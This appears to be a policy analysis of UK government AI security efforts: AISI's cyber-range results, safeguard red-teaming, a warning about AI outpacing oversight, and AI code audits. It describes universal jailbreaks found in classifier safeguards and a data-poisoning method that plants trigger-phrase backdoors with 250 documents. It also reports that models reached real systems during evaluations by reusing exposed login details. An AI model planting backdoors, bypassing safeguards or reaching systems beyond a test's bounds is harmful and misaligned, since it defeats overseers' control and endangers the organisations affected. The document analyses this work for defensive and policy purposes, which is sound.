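AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, all tested with their cyber safeguards off:

| Model | Runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
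|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Headlines mostly cited GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with building it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

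GPT-5.6 Sol fails Zero Energy but nearly completes The Last Ones, so Zero Energy must be a good deal harder, though AISI can't say by how much. AISI also accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Because Sol always fails Zero Energy and its successors always pass, the test has a short useful life. It can still show that GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, but it can't show how much harder a network either model could manage, so AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

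AISI's staff seem to have been most struck by how the models worked. Both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, forming ideas about where it might be weak, running experiments and making or repairing their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its ranges before. It matters because a company can look for known methods of attack, but will find it much harder to prepare for one that an attacker invents on the spot.

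### What a simulated network can't show

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, each against the same network. The results show that it can reliably break that network, but they don't establish what share of real companies' networks it could break.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. It isn't obvious whether these differences make it easier or harder to attack. A larger network gives an intruder more ways in but is harder to navigate. Real users make mistakes that an attacker can exploit, but they also notice when something odd happens.

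The biggest omission is probably the defenders. Zero Energy has automatic security controls but no team monitoring it, so nobody responded when a model set off alarms. In April AISI was planning ranges with active monitoring and people or systems that respond during an attack, but it has so far reported only part of that. A median attack of 15 hours would give an alert security team time to notice and cut off the affected machines, though a firm with nobody on duty overnight would be much less protected.

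AISI gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended, though no passwords or other login details, so in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold. The Last Ones also starts inside the network, so neither result shows a model breaking in from outside and going on to take full control. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

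Companies should perhaps not take much comfort from this. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These cases suggest that the first step of an attack is often the easy one. They also show that testing a model that is good at hacking carries its own risk, and AISI kept the internet disconnected throughout Zero Energy.

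AISI has also tested models on something closer to a working system. Over two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for faults in a trial copy of the institute's own research platform, and AISI found and fixed several real ones. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran a similar study on government systems. Both exercises show that the models' skill carries over to networks not designed as tests, but they don't replace testing on a cyber range, because the models were helping the systems' owners and had no defenders to evade.

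So far, actual attacks look less impressive than Zero Energy. In late September, companies were issuing a record number of software fixes, but there was no matching rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, and exploited only familiar weaknesses. For most organisations, the finding about open-weight models is probably a better guide to the next few months than the one about Zero Energy.

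### What the developers repaired

The clearest evidence that AISI's work has changed models comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which described their joint work with the institute in autumn 2025. AISI and CAISI had red-teamed several successive versions of the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found various ways to bypass them, including "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic adjusted particular filters, changed the design of the safeguards, and used the findings to improve its monitoring and its plans for handling incidents.

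AISI's testing with OpenAI focused on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Its researchers found more than a dozen weaknesses over repeated rounds of testing. OpenAI responded by changing the products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers.

CAISI, the American body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker take control of a user's session or impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, the fastest repair in these accounts. Whittaker helpfully separates CAISI's findings from AISI's, since readers could easily credit this discovery to AISI.

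The testing seems to have led to repairs, since companies have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, and OpenAI gives a rough number. It is less clear how much the repairs achieved. The companies chose which findings to describe, and Whittaker's summary has no figures for how serious the weaknesses were or how much longer the safeguards took to break afterwards. Comparing how long the same testers took before and after a repair would be more informative than counting fixes.

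AISI probably found some problems only weeks before someone else would have. Google DeepMind, for instance, has used Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode to test its models, including Gemini 3, and the large developers have their own red teams. Other discoveries may have depended on skills and access that few outsiders have. It's impossible to say how many fall into each group without knowing what would have been found if AISI hadn't tested the models.

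The repairs also protect only the models that receive them. If open-weight models can match closed ones after four to seven months, a criminal who can't get past Anthropic's safeguards may wait for an open-weight model instead. The repairs still help, since half a year is long enough to fix a lot of software, but how much they help depends on what everyone else does in that time.

### Warnings to everyone else

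The NCSC has tried to persuade organisations to use AISI's test results. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC issued its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. This is probably the most direct example of AISI's testing leading to advice that an ordinary company might follow. The two bodies had worked together on the range, so the NCSC's experts knew its limitations and didn't have to rely on press reports.

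Despite its post's stronger title, the NCSC cautions against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, which quotes the post at length. The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if someone responds in time.

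The NCSC first asks technical staff to take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there. It then asks them to repair what remains within hours, where days might once have been acceptable, and to plan to replace or remove exposed systems they can't repair or monitor. It also tells organisations that a cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. The centre admits that little of this is new, but AISI's results add a reason to do it sooner and a rough deadline. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027. If the lag AISI reported still holds, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June.

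That date is less certain than it looks, because AISI measured the lag on less capable models. But a rough date is still more useful to a finance director deciding whether to replace an old server this year or next than a general statement that threats are growing.

### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's advice to ministers goes well beyond hacking. On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the government published the next day. They told Burnham that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months.

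The directors began the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", and went on to warn that on the present course AI's abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them. They were firmer about current safety techniques, writing that these had significant limitations and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes both passages.

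AISI has reason to be more confident about weaknesses in safeguards, which it has spent three years finding, than about how fast AI research will speed up, which is a forecast. Its *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The directors' evidence included the companies' internal figures as well as AISI's own tests, according to the German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). OpenAI reported that AI agents do almost six eight-hour days of work for each day worked by the researcher directing them, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures measure how much work the companies hand to AI,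 and six days of an agent's work may produce much less than six days of a good researcher's.

AISI can attack a model and check a company's claims about its safeguards, but it has no similar way to check how Anthropic arrived at 26%. Google DeepMind's memorandum provides for sharing indicators of accelerating progress, but an indicator calculated by the company is weaker evidence than a test run by AISI. ai-monitor reports that METR, an independent evaluator, has used internal data to estimate that models are now improving about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can therefore do some checking when a developer gives them access.

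Burnham responded mostly through diplomacy. He told the committee that he wanted the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact on AI. One of his principles for the compact is independent verification of how companies develop their systems. G20 leaders won't meet until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

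## Do joint laboratories and start-up programmes produce new security technology?

AISI's tests find weaknesses in models that companies have already built. The government also wants new ways to protect AI, and wants British firms to sell them, so it funds joint research laboratories and programmes that help researchers and engineers start companies. The start-up programmes have helped to create dozens of companies, though the published totals don't show how many would have existed without them. The main laboratory, LASR, is two years old, and it is hard to trace a paper, tool or company to it.

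### How LASR works

LASR is closer to a network than a laboratory, despite its name. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, announced it on 25 November 2024. Its funding came from the Integrated Security Fund, a government fund for national security work, according to LASR (2024). The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* gives the amount as £8.22 million.

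GCHQ, the NCSC, the Foreign Office and DSIT joined on the government side. Plexal also named Dstl and AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, among the launch partners.

Three academic partners do most of the research. Five Oxford departments, from computer science to physics, took on a first group of ten doctoral students. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies the AI supply chain and how prepared countries are for attacks. Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes the other two partners' work. The Alan Turing Institute looks for vulnerabilities in AI models and for ways to detect interference with them. Queen's University Belfast was already working on AI programs that spot malicious software, and on keeping them reliable when attackers disguise that software. It was also trying to prove mathematically that the AI in self-driving vehicles behaves as intended.

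Plexal, LASR's link to industry, runs a workspace in London, organises events and finds small firms with promising ideas.

A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so even students who started soon after the launch will mostly still be working on theirs. It would be unfair to expect much from Oxford's ten doctoral students yet. Some may do their most useful work later, as employees of a security firm or the NCSC, and a count of LASR's products would not include that work.

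The founders called their funding model "catalytic", meaning that initial public money is supposed to attract private money. Oxford wrote that the government expected "substantial industry participation". That target is loose because a company can participate by funding a research team or by sending someone to a workshop.

### Who sets the questions and who owns the results

The Turing's role in LASR includes commissioning research from other universities. The best public guide to how it does this is probably a call for proposals that it issued three months before the launch, as part of a programme with government agencies. That call, the Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024), offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for three to six months' work and set out several dozen questions. They included whether someone could detect tampering with a model from its behaviour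 alone, whether the compressed models that run on phones and industrial sensors are easier to attack than the full-sized originals, and whether a buyer can check a supplier's claim about what data a model was trained on.

The Turing wanted a theorist to lead each project, and it encouraged researchers to report dead ends, which academics usually leave out. Reporting them is sensible because it can save another team months of work, so a short list of successes wouldn't prove that the money was badly spent.

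The call gave low priority to technical research on attacks carried out by AI, though it did ask for better ways to test how well frontier models can hack. The Turing considered much of the work on such attacks speculative and possibly sensitive, and said it wouldn't be the main focus in the first year. Two years later, these attacks are ministers' main worry, which shows how quickly a research agenda in this field can become outdated.

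Companies influence the agenda through Plexal, which invites them to describe problems they have met in adopting AI and to share real examples of vulnerabilities. LASR now groups its work into three areas: the AI supply chain, AI agents, and the computers and networks that AI runs on. No public information shows how much weight the companies' suggestions carry against those of the intelligence agencies.

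It is even less clear who owns the results. At the launch the partners promised to commercialise them "where appropriate", but did not explain who would own patents or share the income. The Turing's 2024 projects came under a "Research Service Agreement", which applicants could request by email. The Turing also added VAT to the funding, which suggests that it was buying a service rather than awarding a grant. Buyers of research often keep the rights to the results, whereas universities usually keep those rights when a grant funds the work.

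An academic who owns an invention can start a company and use the invention to raise money. If the state owns it, the agencies can use it freely, but the academic may need a licence before approaching an investor. Either arrangement could serve national security, but only academic ownership fits easily with LASR's commercial aims.

### What LASR has produced

LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* explains why its three research areas matter, but results that any partner credits to the laboratory are much harder to find. In May 2026, the section of LASR's home page meant for doctoral vacancies still contained placeholder text. Plexal has archived LASR Connect, an online community it set up for researchers and firms.

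LASR's neglected website is weak evidence about its research. Some of the work may be secret, since GCHQ is a partner, and some may have appeared in journals under university names without mentioning LASR. But the public cannot tell whether LASR is doing productive work in secret or doing very little, and two years is long enough for six-month projects to have reported something.

It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and credit LASR with everything its partners do. Plexal's *Exploring the future of AI security as LASR Lates launches in London* describes a LASR event where a speaker discussed a paper by Oxford and the World Economic Forum on the risks and rewards of AI in cyber security. One of the paper's main recommendations was to ask, for each use of AI, whether the benefit justifies the risk. Discussing the paper at a LASR event doesn't make it LASR's research.

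### The 250-document study

The best-documented result from organisations linked to LASR is a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the text that a model learns from. Anthropic, AISI, the Turing and a research group at Oxford published it in October 2025. There is no sign that LASR paid for it, so it too can't count as one of the laboratory's results, but it does show what joint research in this field can find out.

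Developers train language models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can publish. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* explains that an attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. For example, if someone publishes many pages in which a rare phrase is always followed by nonsense, a model trained on them may learn to write nonsense whenever the phrase appears but otherwise behave normally. Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because testers wouldn't know the phrase.

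Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of a model's training text. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because developers train them on so much text that the attacker would have to publish an implausible amount.

The team tested the assumption by planting poisoned documents in the training data of models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in either. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, one that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 on the largest.

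One person could easily write 250 web pages. A developer therefore can't rely on the volume of training text to dilute an attack, and has to search an enormous collection for a very small number of bad documents or test the finished model for backdoors.

The finding has limits. Anthropic notes that the team used simple backdoors that set off low-stakes behaviour. A backdoor that made a model steal data might be harder to plant, and the largest frontier models are probably far bigger than 13 billion parameters. The study describes an attack but doesn't supply a defence. The Turing asked in 2024 for ways to detect and remove backdoors, and this work mainly makes that request more urgent.

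The partnership probably helped here. Few universities have the computing power to train models from scratch, and a company working alone might be slower to publish an unwelcome finding about its own kind of product. Still, Anthropic had the staff and computers to run something similar without a government partner.

### Cisco and private money

Cisco, an American maker of networking and security equipment, became LASR's first technology partner in 2025. McFadden announced the deal at the NCSC's annual conference and called the collaboration a "trailblazer" that others could follow. Plexal describes a collaboration between LASR, Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC, with research and demonstration projects in the North West of England.

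The most concrete part was a ten-week programme for small firms, from late August to the end of October. Plexal led it with Cisco's support and offered participants funding, mentoring and access to tools. The firms were to build and test something in one of three areas, all to do with AI agents:

- protecting the systems through which agents find each other and the services they use, where a false entry could send an agent to an attacker
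- securing the documents that an agent looks up before it answers, and the special hardware that protects data while a computer is working on it
- making security tools for the other systems that agents depend on

These are real problems, and the organisers picked them before ministers regularly gave speeches about agents. Ten weeks is enough to show that an idea might work, but usually too short to make a product that a hospital could rely on. Plexal runs a login page for a "current LASR cohort", so the wider programme is still working with firms, but it doesn't appear to have announced which ones or what they have built.

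It is also unclear how much Cisco contributed. Cisco's *Strengthening AI Security* refers to drawing on the company's leadership in cyber security and innovation, which sounds more like expertise than money. Plexal promised the small firms funding but did not say how much or whether it came from Cisco or the government. LASR's partners don't seem to have published a total for private contributions, so the "catalytic" model remains an intention.

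Even a total for private contributions could overstate how much new research funding LASR had attracted. If Cisco gave £1 million that it would otherwise have spent on the same research elsewhere in Britain, LASR would have added nothing to British funding. If Cisco would otherwise have spent the money on that research in California, Britain would have gained £1 million, but the worldwide total would be unchanged.

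### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government secured private partners for the AI Biosecurity Lab, announced on 24 October 2026, before the lab existed. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises £100 million of public money, about twelve times LASR's initial budget. OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million between them. The lab will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

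It will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee. The government wants philanthropists to contribute too. The UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl are partners in the wider biosecurity initiative. Basecamp Research, a London company that makes AI models for biology, will share its models and expertise. Google DeepMind's scientists will join research projects, and the company "will look to" provide access to its models, which is not a firm commitment.

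The government describes the lab as having up to £300 million in backing, but Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share isn't cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits along with technical support. Credits are a prepaid allowance for a company's services, so the lab can't use them to pay a virologist, rent a building or buy a freezer. It also can't use Anthropic's credits on a rival's models. OpenAI's computing credits may be more flexible if the lab can use them to run other developers' software.

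The value of the credits to the lab depends on what it would otherwise have bought. If it had planned to spend £5 million of its own money on AI models, the first £5 million of credits would free that cash for staff and equipment. The other £195 million would be worth only what the extra use added to the research. That could be a great deal if the lab set thousands of agents to work on vaccine designs, or very little if its scientists were waiting for the results of animal tests.

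The most valuable part of the offer may be the "trusted" access that both companies have promised. Scientists working on vaccines often need to ask about the same dangerous organisms that a model's safeguards block questions about, and trusted access would presumably give approved researchers answers that the public versions would refuse. The lab couldn't buy this access from a company unwilling to sell it. But the arrangement also makes the lab depend on two American companies for something it can't easily replace, and the credits give those companies a stake in a body close to the government that tests their models.

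Such offers are becoming common. Earlier in October the chip maker Nvidia also pledged computing power, worth $250 million, to British AI safety research, according to Stan.

The Biosecurity Lab has no results yet. The announcement didn't name a director, a site, a start date or the period the £100 million covers. The lab should be easier to evaluate than LASR because its tasks have measurable outcomes. Within the lab's first year, the government could ask for its system to be tested on old hospital data, to measure how many days earlier it would have detected a past outbreak. A vaccine will take longer, since AI may shorten the design stage but regulators will still want trials.

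### What the start-up programmes report

The government has helped people start cyber security companies for much longer than it has run AI laboratories. Its start-up programmes cover cyber security in general, so most of the companies probably have little to do with AI, but the programmes are the best evidence available on whether such support works.

CyberASAP helps academics turn research into companies. The UK government's *New plans to supercharge UK cyber sector*, published in June 2025, reports that the programme had helped create 34 companies, which had raised over £43 million. Ministers promised it up to £10 million more over four years and set a target of another 25 companies and £30 million of investment by 2030.

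The first 34 companies raised about £1.3 million each on average, and the target for the next 25 works out at £1.2 million each, so the government expects the next group to do about as well as the first. If it hits the target, the programme will have cost up to £400,000 of public money per company, and investors will have put in three pounds for each public pound. The amounts probably vary widely between companies, as two or three often raise most of the money in a group like this.

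Cyber Runway is for existing start-ups and small firms. The same announcement included up to £6 million to build on it by helping companies grow and sending them on trade missions. *A UK Cyber Growth Action Plan* (Cooper, Greenwood and colleagues, 2025) cites DSIT's 2023 evaluation of Cyber Runway and concludes that Cyber Runway and CyberASAP have been good at training founders to think about customers, but that founders need more support. This finding is about founders' skills and does not show whether their products are good.

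NCSC for Startups, which the agency ran with Plexal, was more selective. It accepted more than 70 companies and gave them contacts and publicity. Cooper and colleagues call it "clearly beneficial", but add that it stopped short of getting the government to buy anything. It is strange that departments with serious security problems still bought from other suppliers when the country's leading cyber security agency had picked these companies as promising.

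A department may have had good reason not to buy from a company with eight employees, which could go bankrupt and leave nobody to repair the software. But if the state won't accept that risk with a company the NCSC has picked, a private buyer has even less reason to.

### What founders and buyers told the Growth Action Plan

The *Growth Action Plan* is the fullest recent account of why these programmes achieve less than ministers hope. The government commissioned it from the University of Bristol and Imperial College London. Between May and July 2025, their researchers interviewed or held discussions with 93 people, including founders, investors, academics, officials and the heads of security at large organisations.

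The sector that participants described employed about 67,300 people in more than 2,100 companies in 2024, and its revenue had risen 12% in a year. They thought the country wasn't short of technical talent or ideas, but that companies had trouble later, when they needed somewhere realistic to test their products and a first important customer.

Many participants described public research funding as too small, too scattered and too focused on the earliest stage. A start-up can survive on one grant after another, but this keeps it in "campaign mode" and leaves less time to find customers. Some participants said it also pushes companies away from making products and towards selling specialised services. Others complained that too many start-ups take too long to fail. Support programmes can make this worse by keeping weak companies going, and can then count those companies as survivors.

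Heads of security have tight budgets, and many complained that suppliers exaggerated how new their products were and underestimated the work of installing them. Most therefore buy from big, familiar brands, and grants and training courses do little to change that.

The report gives the historical example of the Jericho Forum, which a group of mostly British heads of security formed in 2002 because they thought that defending the edge of a company's network no longer worked well. They argued for protecting data and systems wherever they were. Their argument prepared the way for "zero trust", a design in which a system checks every user and device, even those already inside the network. Suppliers built the products from an idea that came from the people who had the problem.

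Cooper and colleagues want customers involved much earlier. They suggest that the NCSC check start-ups' technical claims and that DSIT introduce the good ones to departments. DSIT ceased to exist ten months after they published this, and it isn't clear who would now make the introductions. They also recommend copying the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests public money in start-ups alongside private investors. Its deals don't happen without private money, so anyone can see whether that money has arrived. The £25 million challenge fund that HM Treasury has attached to Cyber Shield could bring some small firms closer to a real customer.

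Interviews can show how a programme goes wrong but not how much difference it makes. The founders in the study stood to gain from asking for more support. People whose companies had collapsed years ago might have been the best judges of how useful the support was, but they were probably harder to find.

### What would show that a programme worked

People who went through CyberASAP started 34 companies. To measure the programme's effect, an evaluator needs to estimate how many of those companies would have existed without it. If 20 would have been started anyway, CyberASAP added 14. But if the other 14 would have been started a year later, the programme only brought them forward by a year.

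The count overstates what accelerators achieve because they try to choose strong applicants, who tend to do well with or without help. A programme that chooses well will have impressive graduates even if it teaches them nothing.

The money raised may also overstate the programme's benefit. An investor who puts £1 million into a CyberASAP company might otherwise have invested it in another British start-up that never applied. The programme would report the full £1 million, but the country would have gained only the extra value of backing a better company. Growth in the whole sector can't reveal the programme's effect either, because the £43 million raised over several years is far too small to show up in an industry whose revenue was £13.2 billion in 2024 alone.

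A better method is to compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Suppose judges score applications out of 100 and accept everyone with 70 or more. A company that scored 71 is probably much like one that scored 69, so if the accepted companies do clearly better over the next three years, the programme is a likely cause. With only a few dozen companies the result would be very uncertain, so an evaluator would have to combine several years of applicants. Drawing lots among the borderline cases would be better still, although ministers might find it hard to justify to the companies that lost.

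The evaluator would also need a better measure of success than investment. Investors back a company when they expect it to make money, and it may do so even if its product doesn't stop attacks, because some buyers can't easily judge security. It would be more useful to measure whether independent testers can break a system less often once it has the product, and how many organisations still use the product two years later.

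Research laboratories could use the same approach. The Turing and Plexal presumably have records of the proposals they turned down. If the researchers behind the best rejected proposals found money elsewhere and published similar work, LASR's funding made little difference. If they dropped the subject, the funding probably mattered, even where the funded projects failed.

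## What happened when departments used commercial AI to check their own code?

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) had civil servants use frontier models to search government software for security flaws. They reported 407 findings, paid £13,000 for the models and fixed every weakness they considered critical. The project was much smaller than LASR but had figures to publish after a month, whereas LASR has shown little that can be traced to it after two years. GC3 published no comparison with the tools and testers that departments already had, so it is hard to say whether AI did better.

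### A month of weekly sessions

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) on 12 June 2026, says GC3 ran the pilot because tests on simulated networks, like AISI's, give only a limited idea of how useful a model will be on real systems. GC3 held weekly in-person sessions with teams from nine government organisations and specialists from AISI and the NCSC. Each team got access to models and built its own tools. The organisers noted what worked each week, and the teams built on it.

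The teams worked on different code and changed their methods as they went, which was a sensible way to find flaws quickly but makes the results hard to compare. If one team found more flaws than another, the reason could have been its method, its engineers or the state of the software it checked.

The teams searched only public code. Since 2017, public bodies have generally had to publish the software they write (Kobie, 2026, *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*). The policy lets departments reuse each other's work and lets outsiders improve it, but attackers can read the code too. The main advantage for GC3 was speed, because departments had reviewed the code before publishing it and could send it to an AI company with little further checking.

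NHS England has become less supportive of the open-code policy and has closed some of its code repositories, the online folders where developers keep a program's files. The Government Digital Service then issued AI guidance that kept openness as the default, as OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) describes. Closing a repository hides a flaw from new readers but doesn't repair it, and anyone who copied the code earlier still has that copy.

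### Three ways to use a model

One team ran each repository through a chain of six AI agents. The first decided what deserved attention, and the rest validated the suspected flaw, audited the code, traced how an attacker might reach the weak point, judged the result and wrote a summary. Each agent had instructions to challenge the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line of the results and decided what to pass on.

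Another team started with ordinary scanners, which apply fixed rules and give the same answer every time. Gitleaks, for example, looks for passwords and keys that a programmer has left in the code. The team ranked the scanners' results and gave them to a model as leads. The model then read the code itself against two standard catalogues of software weaknesses, tried to combine separate findings into a working attack, and checked whether each finding was real. Two flaws that look minor separately may together let an attacker in.

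A third department turned what it had learned from an audit of hundreds of its services into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude models, each for a different kind of problem. Staff who had not worked on the audit could then apply the same checks to every repository.

GC3 concluded that how a team organised the work mattered more than which model it used. The best results came from giving a model one narrow job at a time, inside a process that people had designed. GC3 also reported that the models followed flaws from one service into another, which it said ordinary scanners can't do. For example, a booking service might assume that the login service has checked a user's identity, while the login service leaves that check to the booking service. Each program may look fine alone, and the flaw appears only when someone reads both.

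### The most serious flaw

The findings included flaws that could let an attacker get past a login, see private data or run commands on a government machine. GC3 described one critical flaw in detail. It affected a repository supporting an important digital service, which GC3 didn't name.

The repository was on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it. GitHub can run jobs automatically, such as testing a proposed change, and it normally restricts what these jobs can do when the proposal comes from a stranger. In this repository, though, a comment on someone else's proposal could start a job, and the restriction didn't apply to jobs started that way. The job copied text from the comment into a step where the computer would execute it. A stranger could therefore have run commands on GitHub's machine by putting them in a comment.

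An intruder might have used this flaw to steal the digital keys used by the automated jobs, then approved or altered changes to the code. That would have taken further steps, and GC3 found no sign that anyone had tried. News reports in December described a flaw that could have let an outsider run code on a government digital service. This is probably the same flaw. If so, the outsider's commands would first have run on the machine that processes the code, and the service itself would have been at risk only later.

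### What £32 pays for

Dividing £13,000 by 407 gives about £32 of model usage per finding. The £13,000 covers only the tokens that the models used, not the pay of everyone who attended the sessions, built the tools, checked the results and repaired the code, so £32 isn't the full cost of confirming or fixing a flaw.

If, hypothetically, an engineer costs £400 a day and takes half a day to check each finding, checking all 407 would cost £81,400, more than six times the bill for the models. If the engineer also had to reject two false alarms for every finding that survives, checking would cost about £244,000. Including the models, the total would be roughly £630 per surviving finding, before any repairs.

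An attacker spends less than a defender because they can ignore most of the list, stop at the first flaw that works, and do not have to fix anything. At GC3's prices, a criminal group could afford to search the same public code.

The 407 findings also weren't all new or dangerous. Departments already knew about some of them and had other protections in place. GC3 did not publish:

- how many reports the teams rejected as false alarms
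- how many of the 407 were critical, serious or minor
- how many of them ordinary scanners or human testers would have found in the same code.

The last omission matters most to anyone deciding whether to pay for more AI. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a London conference in June that government was finding flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. He is in a good position to know, but a conference remark can't replace a comparison. GC3 may already have part of that comparison, because the team that ran ordinary scanners first presumably kept their output and could count how many confirmed flaws appeared only after the model checked the code.

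GC3 could also estimate how many flaws the teams missed by giving the same repository to two of them. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so if the teams work independently, its 30 are probably about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 60, of which the teams have found 50. Teams using similar models would tend to miss the same flaws, so the true total would probably be higher. Even so, a rough estimate of the flaws that remain would help a department more than a count of those already found.

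### AISI's attack on its own platform

AISI spent two weeks searching a trial copy of its research platform. The search is a useful check on the GC3 pilot because AISI tried several methods on the same target. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains that staff imagined an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal login details.

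The easiest method to start was to point a commercial coding agent at the platform's private source code and ask for a security review. This produced the most reports of "high" and "critical" flaws, but also the most noise. An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported flaws were less serious than the model had rated them, or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate trade-offs by AISI. Only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method ended up taking the most staff time.

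The other two methods took more preparation. In one, AISI let an agent loose in the trial copy and told it to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see. In the other, a security researcher directed the model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand. Both methods found a mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could have exploited it to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. The attack needed five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise used less than £1,000.

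GC3's teams only read source code, which was the noisiest method in AISI's test. Their agents and staff filtered the results, so the 407 findings are probably more reliable than the raw output AISI started with. But it would be unwise to treat them all as confirmed ways into government systems, or to compare £32 with AISI's £150, which bought a complete, working attack.

AISI's test only partly supports GC3's conclusion that the choice of model matters less than the process. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, but only the most capable ones combined several flaws into a longer attack. A cheaper model may be enough for a first search of the code, but longer attacks still require one of the most capable.

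The test also showed a problem with detection. The trial copy had the same monitoring as the real platform, and one basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use other people's access rights. GC3 reported that nobody had exploited any of the 407 findings, but this is reassuring only if departments had monitoring that would have detected exploitation.

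### How 407 became 1,352

In October the government gave a larger total. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that two pilots had used AI to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories across 18 departments, or about two and a half per repository. The Cabinet Office linked its announcement that day to GC3's June study, so the total probably includes 407 findings from the first pilot and 945 from the second.

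Accounts of what happened to the flaws vary. In June GC3 said that departments had fixed all the critical ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported this as hundreds "discovered and patched". By October ministers said that the pilots had addressed all 1,352, though the Cabinet Office's announcement also called them "potential" vulnerabilities. A department can address a finding without fixing the code, for instance by confirming that another protection already blocks the attack, and this may well be the right decision. GC3's narrower claim, that departments fixed every critical flaw, is easier to rely on, even without a figure for how many there were.

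On 1 December, the day after Burnham discussed the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) presented the same total as bad news, saying it raised "serious concerns" about the systems people rely on. The total alone doesn't show whether the news is good or bad, because a department with a high count may have bad software or may have searched more carefully than the others. A breakdown by department or severity would make the total more informative, but Chapman (2026) points out in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that the government hasn't published one.

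Chapman also reports £24 million in funding to expand the work, known as Project Dromos. That is more than 1,800 times what GC3 spent on models in the first pilot. The plan is to cover more systems and speed up repairs, starting with those at highest risk, so much of the money will probably be spent on people. If so, the budget will reflect the real costs better than the figure of £32 per finding does.

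### What an outsider found

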